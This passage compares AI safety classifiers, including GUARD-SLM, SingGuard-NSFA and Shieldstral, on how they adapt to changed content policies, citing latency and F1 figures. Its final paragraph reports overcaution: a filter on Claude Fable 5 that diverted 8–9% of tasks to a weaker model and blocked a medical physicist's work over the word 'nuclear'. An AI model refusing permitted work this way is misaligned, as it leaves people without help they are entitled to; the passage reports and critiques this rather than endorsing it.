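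Policy changes are hardest for a classifier like GUARD-SLM's, which learned only to separate benign from malicious prompts. A cybersecurity company might want to allow questions about malware that a school would block. With GUARD-SLM, the company would have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. SingGuard-NSFA can add a category by training one new head, and going from 5 to 50,000 heads adds only 9 milliseconds. Probes on a small model's own activations could use the same approach, since each extra linear probe needs only a few kilobytes.

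An operator can adapt Shieldstral to a new policy by rewriting the question it is given, without retraining it. On policies that differ from its training categories, it reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the much larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which reasons at length before answering. Calvi and colleagues generated this test with language models, so an operator should also test the question on real prompts.

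Separate classifiers can also block too much. The Decoder describes complaints about the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In one evaluation, the filter sent 8–9% of tasks to a weaker model. A medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear". A Shieldstral operator could try to fix this by rewriting the question, but a GUARD-SLM operator would need to collect benign medical prompts and retrain.
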